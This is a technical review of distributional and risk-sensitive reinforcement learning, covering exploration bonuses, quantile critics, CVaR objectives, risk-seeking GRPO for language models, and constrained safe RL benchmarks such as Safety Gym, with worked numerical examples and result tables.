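A few games can dominate that average, as with C51's mean score. One game on which the total rose from 10 to 1,010 would add about 200 points to the average. The result on the hard games is more informative, and DLTV also had a clearly higher median human-normalized score.

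The comparison changes several things at once. DLTV replaces ε-greedy exploration, so part of its gain may come from no longer taking random actions. In the published algorithm, the bonus also helps select the next action used in the bootstrapped target, so it affects both which transitions the agent collects and what the critic learns from each one.

In a narrower test on Venture, keeping the bonus but holding its multiplier constant made performance fall sharply. This supports the view that a lasting bonus for spread in the return distribution is harmful, though the test covers only one game.

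In CARLA, a driving simulator, the agent received −1 for each infraction, such as a collision or driving on the pavement, and a small reward for progress. QR-DQN did about as well as DQN, while DLTV reached near-optimal rewards twice as fast as QR-DQN. Learning the distribution made little difference on this task until the agent used it to choose which actions to try. DLTV's gains don't explain why QR-DQN beat DQN on Atari, because they are gains over QR-DQN, which already learns the distribution but has no exploration bonus.

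Another limitation is that the shrinking factor depends on the total time t and not on how often the agent has tried a particular action. On Atari, Mavrin and colleagues used c = 50, which gives a factor of about 1.5 after 10,000 steps and 0.06 after 10 million. If the agent reaches a new room late in training, its bonus for exploring that room is tiny, even though the agent knows nothing about what is inside.

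### QUOTA and the choice of quantile

An agent can also explore by ranking actions by a single quantile of their returns. A high quantile gives an optimistic estimate of an action, and a low one gives a pessimistic one. *QUOTA* (Zhang, Mavrin and colleagues, 2018) showed with two small problems that neither estimate is always better.

Both problems are chains of states with a reward of 10 at the left end. In each state the agent can move left or move up, and moving up ends the episode. In the first chain, each move left gives a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and moving up gives 0. In the second, each move left gives a reward of −0.1, and moving up gives a random reward with mean 0. The table compares the immediate rewards at three quantile levels, assuming the random reward in the second chain has a standard deviation of 0.2.

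| | Low quantile (1/6) | Mean | High quantile (5/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1, left | −0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Chain 1, up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain 2, left | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Chain 2, up | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

Until the agent finds the reward of 10, the averages give it no reason to move left in the first chain and a reason not to in the second. A high quantile favours moving left in the first chain, and a low quantile favours it in the second. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments that counted the steps each agent needed to find the best policy, averaged over ten trials. The optimistic agent was the fastest in the first chain and did poorly in the second as the chain grew longer, and the pessimistic agent had the opposite results.

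Q-learning did poorly in both chains, and so did a quantile agent that chose actions by their average estimated return. Learning the distributions didn't help the quantile agent explore, which is further evidence against an accidental benefit, at least when the agent stores its estimates in a table.

The chains also show that a quantile gives little information about where the unknown reward is. Optimism works in the first chain because the noise happens to be on the path to the goal, while pessimism works in the second because the noise is on the exit. Moving the noise would reverse which strategy works, even if the goal stayed in the same place.

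Zhang and colleagues' agent, QUOTA, therefore learns which part of the distribution to use. On Atari it divides 200 quantiles into ten groups of 20 and ranks actions by their average within one group at a time. It also learns a separate set of values that estimate how much reward follows from using each group. At every step the agent has a 1% chance of choosing a group again, so each choice lasts about a hundred steps on average. In the two chains, where it kept the same group for a whole episode, QUOTA performed almost as well as the best agent in each.

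QUOTA did better than QR-DQN on 23 of 49 Atari games and worse on 14, with three runs per game and ignoring differences of 3% or less. On the ten games that had been hardest for DQN, it collected 97% more reward during training on average. It also did better on five of six robot tasks, but on six others the results varied too much to compare.

QUOTA chooses its groups of quantiles at random early in training, so it behaves more randomly than QR-DQN. To check whether this alone explained the gain, Zhang and colleagues gave QR-DQN extra random actions, with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0 over all of training. QUOTA finished ahead of this version on 27 games and behind on 14. It also collected more reward during training on 42 games and less on five, but that comparison is unfair to QR-DQN because random actions are often useless, whereas QUOTA still takes an action that looks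 good by some standard when it picks a group at random.

### Ensembles and randomized risk

An ensemble avoids the slot-machine problem by measuring how much several estimates of the average differ. Bootstrapped DQN (Osband et al., 2016) has several output heads that each predict Q-values. It picks one head at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. After 10,000 plays, every head would estimate the first slot machine's average at about 10, however widely the payouts vary, so the agent would move to the machine that pays 12. On a machine the agent has hardly tried, the heads' estimates could still differ, and some would lead the agent to play it.

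Quantiles do not converge in this way. The slot machine's lower quantiles stay at 0 and its upper quantiles at 20, however long the agent trains. When Zhang and colleagues copied Bootstrapped DQN's schedule by following a random group of quantiles for each episode, performance improved only on certain tasks. They suggested combining the methods by applying an ensemble, or counts of how often the agent has visited each state, to every quantile estimate. Mavrin and colleagues note that most such methods add substantial computation, while DLTV reuses quantiles that the critic already predicts.

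A randomized risk criterion keeps the quantiles but changes how the agent weights them at each decision. If the agent ranked the two slot machines by a single quantile chosen at random, it would value the noisy one at 0 half the time and at 20 the other half. It would no longer play that machine every time, but it would still waste half its plays there. The randomness therefore has to shrink during training until the agent ranks actions by their averages again. As with DLTV, a schedule set in advance doesn't account for which actions the agent still needs to learn about.

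A Bayesian critic addresses this more directly by representing uncertainty about the return distribution itself. For the slot machine, it could assign a probability near 1 to equally likely payouts of 0 and 20, leaving no reason to explore further. In *Exploring Uncertainty in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Antonov and Dayan examined several distributional algorithms as tools for exploration and proposed a Bayesian version of the categorical update, which converged to a close approximation of the true return distribution.

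## Training for bad outcomes and its effect on the average

C51 and QR-DQN learn the distribution of returns but use only its mean to choose actions. A tail-aware objective gives extra weight to extreme outcomes, usually the worst ones. Agents trained this way sometimes earn more on average than risk-neutral agents, even though risk-neutral agents are trained to maximize only the average.

### With perfect training

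If training were perfect, optimizing for bad outcomes could at best match the average return of risk-neutral training, which would find the policy with the highest average. Suppose one action returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 8. The first action returns 9 on average. An agent that maximizes CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes values the first action at 0 and the second at 8, so it chooses the second and gets 1 less on average.

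Other tail-aware objectives can lead to either choice. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, lists several common ones and proposes another, the probability that the return reaches a chosen threshold. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, use the exponential criterion

(1/β) log E[exp(βZ)]

which is close to E[Z] + (β/2)Var(Z) when β is small. A negative β therefore penalizes spread, and a positive β rewards it.

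| Objective | Gamble on 10 | Certain 8 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 8 | Gamble |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 0 | 8 | Certain 8 |
| Mean − 0.2 × variance | 7.2 | 8 | Certain 8 |
| Exponential, β = −0.1 | 8.4 | 8 | Gamble |
| Exponential, β = −0.2 | 7.5 | 8 | Certain 8 |
| Probability of reaching 9 | 0.9 | 0 | Gamble |

A mildly risk-averse agent may not lose any average return, as with β = −0.1. Risk aversion also doesn't lower the average return of the optimal policy if the environment is deterministic, because a fixed policy then always gets the same return, so its mean, CVaR and exponential value are equal. Many benchmarks are nearly deterministic, which makes them favourable tests for risk-averse agents.

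### Training shortfall

Real agents don't reach the optimum. The training shortfall is how far a trained policy's average return falls below that of the best policy under its own objective. Replacing a risk-neutral objective with a tail-aware one then changes the average return by

(risk-neutral shortfall − tail-aware shortfall) − loss at the optimum

where the loss at the optimum is the difference between the average returns of the two best policies. Suppose these averages are 100 and 95, so the loss is 5.

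| | Optimum | Shortfall on a hard task | Average return | Shortfall on an easy task | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 100 | 20 | 80 | 2 | 98 |
| Tail-aware | 95 | 10 | 85 | 1 | 94 |

The tail-aware objective halves the shortfall on both tasks, but this recovers more than 5 only on the hard task. An advantage that comes from imperfect training should therefore shrink as training improves, and it should become a disadvantage if the objective reduces the average return at the optimum, even slightly. The same reasoning applies to explicit safety limits.

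The equation holds by definition, so any reason to expect a smaller shortfall from a tail-aware agent has to come from how the agents learn. The shortfall can be negative: in the opening example, a CVaR agent that took the gamble by mistake would average 9, which is 1 more than its optimal policy averages. On large tasks nobody knows the optima, so experiments measure only the total change.

### Correcting overestimated values

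One source of shortfall is overestimation. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 11 three times in four and 9 otherwise, so it averages 10.5, which is 0.5 too high. An agent that bootstraps from the highest estimate adds this error to its targets. If it repeated the error at every step with γ = 0.99, the errors would add up to about 50.

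SAC and TD3 counter the bias by training two critics and using the lower estimate. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, object that this correction is coarse, because an agent cannot take the minimum over one and a half critics, and wasteful, because it ignores every estimate except the lowest. Their method, truncated quantile critics (TQC), keeps SAC's actor and computes the target as follows:

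1. Five critics each predict 25 quantiles of the return for the next state and action.
2. The agent pools the 125 predictions and sorts them.
3. It drops the highest ones, typically two per critic, or 10 of the 125.
4. It multiplies the rest by γ and adds the reward, along with SAC's bonus for random actions.
5. It trains all the quantiles of every critic toward these values with the quantile Huber loss.

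The actor then maximizes the average of all 125 predictions. Dropping the highest ones again would apply the correction twice, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets.

Pooling matters when one critic is much too optimistic. Suppose one critic predicts 8, 9, 10 and 11, and another predicts 8, 10, 12 and 18. The average of all eight is 10.75. Dropping the two highest, 12 and 18, which both come from the optimistic critic, lowers the average to 9.33.

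The average of the lowest 92% of the predictions is their CVaR at η = 0.92, so TQC trains its critics on a mildly risk-averse target. If the predictions were already accurate, this would introduce an error. An action that returns 100 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise has a mean return of 5, but the lowest 92% of its outcomes are all 0. TQC can therefore undervalue actions whose value depends on rare successes.

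Kuznetsov and colleagues first tested the correction in an environment with one state and noisy rewards, where they could calculate the true values. Over 100 seeds, TQC's errors were smaller and varied less than those from averaging several critics or taking their minimum. They then compared TQC with SAC and TD3 on five simulated robots, with ten seeds each.

| Task | Predictions dropped per critic | TD3 | SAC | TQC | TQC against SAC |
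|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 | 3,310 | 2,860 | 3,710 | +30% |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 15,120 | 12,410 | 18,090 | +46% |
| Walker2d | 2 | 5,110 | 5,760 | 7,030 | +22% |
| Ant | 2 | 5,680 | 6,160 | 8,010 | +30% |
| Humanoid | 2 | 5,400 | 7,760 | 9,540 | +23% |

The largest gain came on HalfCheetah, where the best version of TQC dropped no quantiles, so truncation cannot explain it. The gain may come from the quantile loss, the five critics, the larger networks or the removal of SAC's minimum over critics. SAC's results on this task also varied greatly between seeds.

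Truncation had some benefit on Humanoid and Walker2d in tests that added one change at a time. Larger networks alone did not reliably help SAC, while quantile critics improved performance on both tasks. Adding truncation then made the results on Walker2d more stable and seemed to reduce the variation between seeds on Humanoid. Using five critics instead of two improved performance on both tasks again, but training took more than three times as long as with SAC.

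Kuznetsov and colleagues chose TQC's number of dropped predictions separately for each task, which gave it an advantage over the other agents. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats TQC's sensitivity to this number as a practical weakness and looks for a way to set it automatically. Ding and colleagues found that TQC outperformed SAC by a smaller margin, which also suggests that the gains depend on the settings.

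### Risk-averse IQN on Atari

TQC applies its pessimism only to the training targets. IQN can also apply a risk measure when choosing actions, by changing which quantiles it samples. Dabney and colleagues tried several measures on six Atari games and scored every agent by its average return. The risk-seeking agent did much worse than the risk-neutral one on three games and never clearly better, although they had expected risk-seeking agents to explore better.

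Two risk-averse versions did much better than the risk-neutral agent on Asterix and Assault. But the more cautious of the two, which maximized the average return over the worst tenth of outcomes (CVaR), lost some performance on Qbert and Space Invaders.

Dabney and colleagues left the cause open but suggested that risk aversion may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which leads to more reward in many games. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly suggests that avoiding states that end a game can make exploration more efficient. An agent that survives longer reaches later parts of the game and can learn from them.

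If this is right, risk aversion improved the agent's training data more than its value estimates. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, because the risk measure determined both the actions the agent took and the next action used in its training targets. Six games are also a small sample, and the researchers had already used the same six to choose IQN's design.

### Unreliable actions in offline data

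An offline agent cannot try an action to check its estimate. If an action appears only once in the dataset and happens to turn out well, the critic may overvalue it, and later training will not correct the mistake. Conservative Q-learning and the pessimistic offline agent studied by Wang and colleagues handle this by lowering the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly.

A wide return distribution is a different warning sign. Kang and Kwon (2026), in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, consider datasets recorded from several policies of different quality. The same action in the same state may then succeed in some recordings and fail in others, which widens its return distribution. They argue that the agent should favour actions whose returns are both high and consistent. This preference would not protect the agent from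 an action that was recorded only once and succeeded, because a single success gives a narrow distribution. Their agent gets that protection mainly from the actor, which learns to imitate the dataset and proposes eight candidate actions for the critic to rank.

Kang and Kwon rank the candidates by a weighted average of the quantile function:

(δ + 1) × the integral of (1 − u)^δ × quantile(u), for u from 0 to 1

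With δ = 0, this measure is the mean. With δ = 2, the default, it equals the average of the worst of three independent draws from the return distribution. If the return is 0 or 2 with equal probability, all three draws are 2 one time in eight, so the value is 0.25, compared with a mean of 1. Unlike CVaR, which excludes every outcome above its cutoff, this measure still gives good outcomes some weight. The agent computes an approximation on a grid of 101 atoms, which gave the same choice of candidate as the exact formula in 96.9% of the states checked.

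The table compares this measure with others inside the same agent. It gives success rates over five seeds on two mazes that a four-legged robot must cross. In the teleport maze, the teleporters act at random. In the large maze, the data come from erratic exploration.

| Measure used to rank actions | Teleport maze | Large maze, exploratory data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38 ± 7% | 84 ± 2% |
| CVaR | 54 ± 16% | 2 ± 1% |
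| Exponential | 44 ± 16% | 86 ± 4% |
| Mean minus a variance penalty | 46 ± 8% | 85 ± 4% |
| Kang and Kwon's measure | 71 ± 7% | 93 ± 3% |

CVaR raised success in the teleport maze from 38% to 54%. The runs varied widely, so the gap is only about twice its standard error, but Kang and Kwon's own measure has a much clearer lead. The agents differ only in how they rank actions, so these are some of the best-controlled results in favour of risk aversion.

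Success rate differs from average return, however, because the agent loses 1 for every step it takes to reach the goal. A risk-neutral agent might therefore rationally accept a higher chance of failure in exchange for a faster route. This difference could explain part of the gain in the random teleport maze, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because an agent that fails 62% of the time is probably far from any optimum.

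The teleport scores also appear to come from the first of five start-and-goal pairs in that maze. The complete agent reached 71% on that pair, 22% on the fifth, and an average of 57% over all five. Kang and Kwon used δ = 7 in this maze instead of the default, and they also tuned the competing measures separately for each task.

CVaR's 2% score in the large maze is harder to explain. CVaR at η = 1 is the mean, which scored 84%, so the tuning evidently did not include values close to 1. Kang and Kwon attribute the failure to excessive caution. A likely reason is that almost every action in erratic data sometimes leads to failure, so the worst outcomes look equally bad for all actions and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

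Their own measure fails in the same way if δ is too high:

| δ | Giant maze | Large maze, exploratory data | Large humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 44% | 82% | 78% |
| 1 | 54% | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 58% | 94% | 87% |
| 3 | 30% | 91% | 83% |
| 5 | 32% | 0% | 83% |
| 10 | 30% | 0% | 85% |

All three mazes have predictable physics, so risk aversion should not reduce a perfectly trained agent's performance. The collapse in the large maze therefore means that training left the agent further from optimal performance. Increasing risk aversion narrowed this gap up to a point, then widened it.

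### Noisy targets over several steps

Kang and Kwon's agent also uses multi-step targets, which add up the recorded rewards over n steps before bootstrapping:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ × the predicted value after n steps

Information about a distant goal then travels back n steps per update instead of one. But the target now depends on what the recorded policy did after the first action. Erratic steps or luck after that action can therefore make its target misleadingly low or high.

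Flow Q-learning, whose critic is scalar, shows both effects. On the large maze, multi-step targets raised its success rate from 79% to 91% with orderly data but lowered it from 20% to 1% with exploratory data.

Risk aversion can reduce the influence of lucky targets. Suppose one action's targets are 100 one time in ten and otherwise 0, while another's are always 8. The first has the higher mean, 10. But a risk-averse agent that ranks actions by the average of the worst of three draws values the first at only 0.1, so it chooses the second. This choice is a mistake if the agent could really earn 100 one time in ten, but an improvement if those successes depended on later moves that the agent won't repeat.

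Replacing the risk-averse measure with the mean while keeping multi-step targets lowered success from 71% to 38% in the teleport maze, from 58% to 36% in the giant maze and from 87% to 77% in the large humanoid maze. In the comparison of δ values, the mean scored 44% in the giant maze instead of 36%, so differences of several points may be noise.

Kang and Kwon conclude that a narrower return distribution "directly translates into the highest success rates", but their measurements only partly support this. In the teleport maze, CVaR increased the variance of the predicted returns by 8% and still improved the success rate. In the large maze, it reduced the variance by 13% and the success rate collapsed. Reducing the spread is evidently not enough if the risk measure also removes information the agent needs to recognize a good action.

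They also warn that penalizing variance could make an agent too cautious when the environment itself is random. Yet their strongest aversion, δ = 7, worked best in the random teleport maze. They attribute this to the extra noise that the teleporters add to multi-step targets. If that is right, the variance penalty reduced the shortfall by more than any loss it caused at the optimum.

### Discarded successes, caution and slow learning

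The most direct way to train for CVaR is with a policy gradient method, which changes the probabilities of actions according to the returns that followed them. The CVaR version runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst fraction α. It is also one of the least efficient methods, because it discards most episodes. With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, it uses only 20, so it needs about 20 times as much experience as a risk-neutral method for an equally precise update.

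*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows that learning can also stop altogether. In its Guarded Maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. When present, the guard takes away 32 points on average, so the expected loss is 6.4 points, but the short route saves enough steps to have the best average return. A long route around the zone has a better CVaR.

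Early in training, about 90% of episodes reach neither the target nor the guard, so they all end with the same low return. The CVaR method weights each of the worst episodes by its return minus the batch's α-quantile. When the worst 20 episodes all have the same return, each weight is zero and the policy does not change. The method discards the other 380 episodes, including those that reached the target, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success."

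They proved how unlikely the method is to escape. Suppose a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return, where β is larger than α (this β is unrelated to the one in the exponential criterion). With N episodes per batch, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n exp(−2N(β − α)²)

For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, this probability is less than one in ten million even after a million updates. They found similar problems in distributional agents trained for CVaR.

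The remedy starts with risk-neutral training (α = 1) and gradually lowers α. It also chooses difficult conditions, such as episodes with a guard, more often during training so that fewer episodes are wasted. On the maze, a driving task and a task of allocating computer servers, this agent earned a higher average return and a higher CVaR than the standard CVaR method. The standard method's agent drove too far behind the car in front and paid for more servers than it needed. Because the comparison is with another risk-averse agent, these gains show how much poor training can reduce returns, but they don't show that risk aversion raises the average.

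Exponential objectives have a different training problem. Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, show that for small errors the usual loss is approximately

½ exp(−2aV) × (error)²

where V is the predicted value and a is the degree of risk aversion. With a = 1, the same error has a weight of about 22,000 when V is −5 and 0.00005 when V is 5. The critic therefore learns very slowly in good situations and may become unstable in bad ones. Their replacement loss depends only on the error, so it avoids this imbalance.

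Jonnalagadda and colleagues point out that maximizing CVaR over several steps can also produce policies that are inconsistent over time. The plan that looks best at the start may no longer look best halfway through. An agent that reapplies CVaR at every step therefore optimizes something other than the CVaR of the whole return.

### Language models that learn to reason

In reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, *F-GRPO* (2026) and *Start Classifying* both describe a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The average reward therefore equals single-attempt accuracy, the probability that one answer is correct. Researchers also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct.

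Ordinary training often raises single-attempt accuracy by making the model repeat a few familiar approaches, so pass@k may stall or fall. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, respond with a risk-seeking version of GRPO, a method that compares each answer with the others written for the same problem. They use the exponential criterion with a positive β, which moves from the mean toward the maximum reward as β increases. Each answer with reward r gets the weight

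(1/β) × [exp(βr) / (average of exp(βr) over the answers) − 1]

A positive weight makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The table shows the sum of the weights' absolute values for 16 answers to one problem.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Risk-averse, β = −2 | Ordinary | Risk-seeking, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

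Risk-seeking training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, and risk-averse training on problems it nearly always solves. Risk aversion could therefore make familiar answers more reliable, but the model would learn little from a rare success. Jiang and colleagues wanted more exploration, so they trained with positive β. Their approach resembles the exploration bonuses for upper quantiles, but the spread comes from variation in the model's own answers. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes an earlier, more extreme version by Petersen and colleagues, which learns only from episodes whose reward is above a chosen quantile.

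On a single problem, the risk-seeking criterion always rises with the probability of a correct answer, so its best policy also has the highest accuracy. However, training with it can lower average accuracy when a model has to trade one problem against another. With β = 2, success rates of 50% and 40% on two problems score 0.68 on average, while rates of 90% and 10% score 0.60. The first pair scores higher even though its average accuracy is 45% instead of 50%.

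Jiang and colleagues use a simple problem to show how training could still benefit. There are 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action gives 1, but the policy starts out concentrated on another that gives 0.6. Ordinary training settled at 0.6, as did risk-seeking training with β below 4. With β of 4 or more, the policy reached 1. The optimum is the same for every β, so the gain of 0.4 comes entirely from reducing the shortfall.

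Ordinary training can get stuck because it may make the best action less likely. Suppose three actions give rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 80% and 19%. The average reward is 0.49, so the action with reward 0.6 is better than average, and its high probability gives it a much larger update than the best action. With a learning rate of 1, one ordinary gradient step lowers the probability of the best action from 1% to 0.95%, while one step with β = 8 raises it to 1.04%.

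Jiang and colleagues proved that a large enough β always makes the best action more likely in problems of this kind. They also proved that beyond some point a larger β makes the improvement smaller, which matches the slower learning they saw at high β.

They then trained five language models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems, generating 1,024 answers to each problem in most sets. The risk-seeking version consistently improved pass@k over ordinary GRPO, while single-attempt accuracy stayed the same or rose. They attribute this partly to their training weights never reaching zero on easy problems. Several competing methods that train for pass@k directly stop learning from a problem once accuracy passes a threshold such as 1 − k/N, where N is the number of answers. With k = 4 and N = 16, the threshold is 75%, so those methods do nothing to raise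 single-attempt accuracy any further.

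## Whether safety constraints cost performance

A tail-aware objective changes how an agent ranks policies, while a safety constraint rules out some policies regardless of their return. An agent can predict the distribution of returns, prefer safer outcomes, or obey a limit without doing the other two. C51 predicts the distribution but ranks actions by the mean. The exponential criterion favors steadier returns, yet Jonnalagadda and colleagues point out that a scalar value function can express it. An agent with an ordinary critic can obey a limit on its average number of accidents. The higher scores of distributional agents are therefore not direct evidence of how much a limit lowers performance.

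### The constrained decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a cost at each step, separate from the reward. If Jr(π) is the expected return of policy π and Jc(π) its expected total cost, the agent must

maximize Jr(π) subject to Jc(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. The best policy within the limit cannot earn more than the best policy overall, because an unconstrained agent could have chosen it too. If the best policy overall already satisfies the limit, the constraint is slack and costs nothing.

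Suppose policy A earns 10 on average and has an accident in 10% of episodes, while policy B earns 9 and has an accident in 1%. The agent can also stand still, which earns 0 and never causes an accident. With a limit of 5%, the agent can use A in a fraction p of episodes and B in the rest, as long as

0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) ≤ 0.05

The largest allowed p is 0.44, which gives an average return of 9.44. The limit therefore costs 0.56.

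| Accident limit | Best mixture | Average return | Cost of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | A only | 10 | 0 |
| 8% | 78% A, 22% B | 9.78 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 44% A, 56% B | 9.44 | 0.56 |
| 2% | 11% A, 89% B | 9.11 | 0.89 |
| 1% | B only | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 50% B, 50% standing still | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 0% | Standing still | 0 | 10 |

Between 10% and 1%, lowering the limit by one percentage point reduces performance by 0.11. Below 1%, the loss would be 9 per percentage point, because the agent has no safe way to do the task and can only do it less often. How much a safety limit reduces performance therefore depends on which alternatives the agent has.

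The 5% limit applies to the average risk over episodes. Applying it to each episode separately would forbid A, which has a 10% risk whenever the agent uses it, and leave a return of 9. A limit can also apply to the CVaR of the cost, which is the average cost over the highest-cost episodes. If an accident has a cost of 1, the average over the worst tenth of episodes is ten times the accident rate, for rates up to 10%. Limiting that average to 0.3 would allow an accident rate of 3% and a return of 9.22.

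The most common training method uses the Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of Jr(π) − λ[Jc(π) − d]

Training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. In the example, omitting the shared term λd, A is worth 10 − 0.10λ and B is worth 9 − 0.01λ, so they are equal at λ ≈ 11.1. When λ is lower than this, the agent chooses A and breaks the limit, so λ rises until the agent switches to B, and then λ falls again. If the adjustments are small, λ stays near 11.1, and the agent's switches between A and B can produce the mixture.

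A fixed penalty has no such correction. With λ = 5 the agent would always choose A, and with λ = 20 it would always choose B. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) argues that a designer cannot know before training which penalty will give the desired level of safety. It also argues that a cost function such as "do not strike a human" could carry over to new tasks, while a reward for assembling one product would not.

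### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) made it possible to compare constrained agents on a shared set of tasks. Simulated robots move to a target, press buttons or push a box, and each unsafe interaction, such as entering a hazardous area, adds 1 to a total kept separate from the reward. The reward covers only progress on the task, so an agent gets no credit for being safe.

Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 tasks with a limit of 25 on the average cost of a 1,000-step episode. They compared PPO and a related method, TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty at each update. In the table, "excess cost" is the cost above the limit, and PPO without a limit scores 1 on both measures.

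| Agent | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 |

The agents that came close to meeting the limit lost most of their return. CPO lost much less, but it removed less than half of the excess cost, so its higher return does not mean that it gave up less return for the same level of safety.

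Some of the loss came from poor training rather than from the limit itself. PPO with the Lagrangian earned less than TRPO with the Lagrangian, even though it exceeded the limit by more. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, TRPO earned 0.69 without a limit and 0.05 with one, and Ray and colleagues observed that their constrained agents struggled to learn to walk safely at all. They tuned the settings by hand and used three seeds, and nobody knows the best achievable return on these tasks, so the results give no estimate of how much the limit lowers it.

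### Distributional safety critics

A limit on the average cost still allows occasional episodes with very high costs. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with worst-case soft actor-critic, which keeps SAC's scalar critics for the reward and adds a separate critic for the distribution of costs. The actor maximizes the predicted return minus λ times the predicted CVaR of the cost, and λ rises whenever that CVaR is above the limit.

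They tried two critics, one that assumes costs are normally distributed and one that learns quantiles as IQN does. The table shows results on two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25, averaged over ten seeds. In PointGoal, a simple robot moves to a target. In CarButton, a wheeled robot must press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles.

| Agent | Limit applies to | PointGoal return | PointGoal cost | CarButton return | CarButton cost |
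|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No limit | 28.9 | 62.8 | 21.4 | 201.1 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | Mean cost | 17.8 | 24.5 | 0.5 | 26.2 |
| Normal critic | Mean cost | 23.1 | 40.4 | 11.5 | 65.0 |
| Quantile critic | Mean cost | 15.5 | 23.4 | 1.4 | 24.0 |
| Normal critic | Worst half | 19.5 | 37.2 | 7.1 | 58.5 |
| Quantile critic | Worst half | 9.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 | 16.0 |

Only the agents with the quantile critic met the mean limit on both tasks. This is evidence that a richer cost critic can make an agent safer, even when the limit concerns only the mean. But meeting the limit still reduced return, and the agent with the normal critic achieved a higher return because it broke the limit. On PointGoal, PPO with an ordinary scalar critic also met the limit and achieved a higher return than either quantile agent.

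The loss in return varied greatly by task. The quantile agent with a mean limit had a return 46% lower than SAC's on PointGoal and 93% lower on CarButton. On an easier task with a single fixed hazard, the normal critic with the stricter limit reduced the cost from 18.5 to 6.2, while the return fell only from 0.87 to 0.66.

One of Yang and colleagues' smaller tests, a game about spies, is simple enough to calculate how much return a cost limit removes at the optimum. A spy goes on 100 missions and chooses a risk level a between 0 and 1 for each. The average reward per mission is 0.25 + a + 0.25a², and the average cost is a. Without a limit, the best choice is a = 1 on every mission, which earns 150 at a cost of 100. With a limit of 25 on the average total cost, the best strategy is to take full risk on a quarter of the missions and none on the rest. This earns 56.25, so the limit removes 62.5%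 of the return even with perfect training. In the experiments, the average return fell further as Yang and colleagues applied the limit to a smaller and more costly share of episodes.

Tail limits can compare more favourably when all the agents are constrained. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023), an agent with distributional critics and a limit on the worst quarter of costs had the fewest violations and the highest reward on CarButton among the constrained agents tested, though it still did not satisfy the limit. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) combined a quantile cost critic with a CVaR limit and a different way of training the reward critics. Its agent had the lowest cost on seven of ten tasks, with competitive returns. These results suggest that better methods can reduce the training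 shortfall under a limit, but they do not show that a constrained agent gets as much reward as an unconstrained one.

### A walking robot with a limit on its worst returns

A safety constraint can apply to the return itself instead of a separate cost. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained a four-legged robot to follow speed commands by maximizing its mean return while keeping the return's CVaR above a minimum. Falling or stumbling lowers the return, so the return already partly measures safety.

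The minimum rose as the robot improved, moving 30% of the way toward the current α-quantile of returns at each step. Since this quantile is never below the CVaR, the constraint usually stays active. It works more like a continual push to improve the worst episodes than a fixed safety requirement.

In the training environment, the agent with a limit on the worst quarter of returns learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached about the same mean. Two agents that directly maximized CVaR learned less from their successes. The constrained agent kept the mean as its objective, which seems to have avoided the waste that Greenberg and colleagues found in CVaR training.

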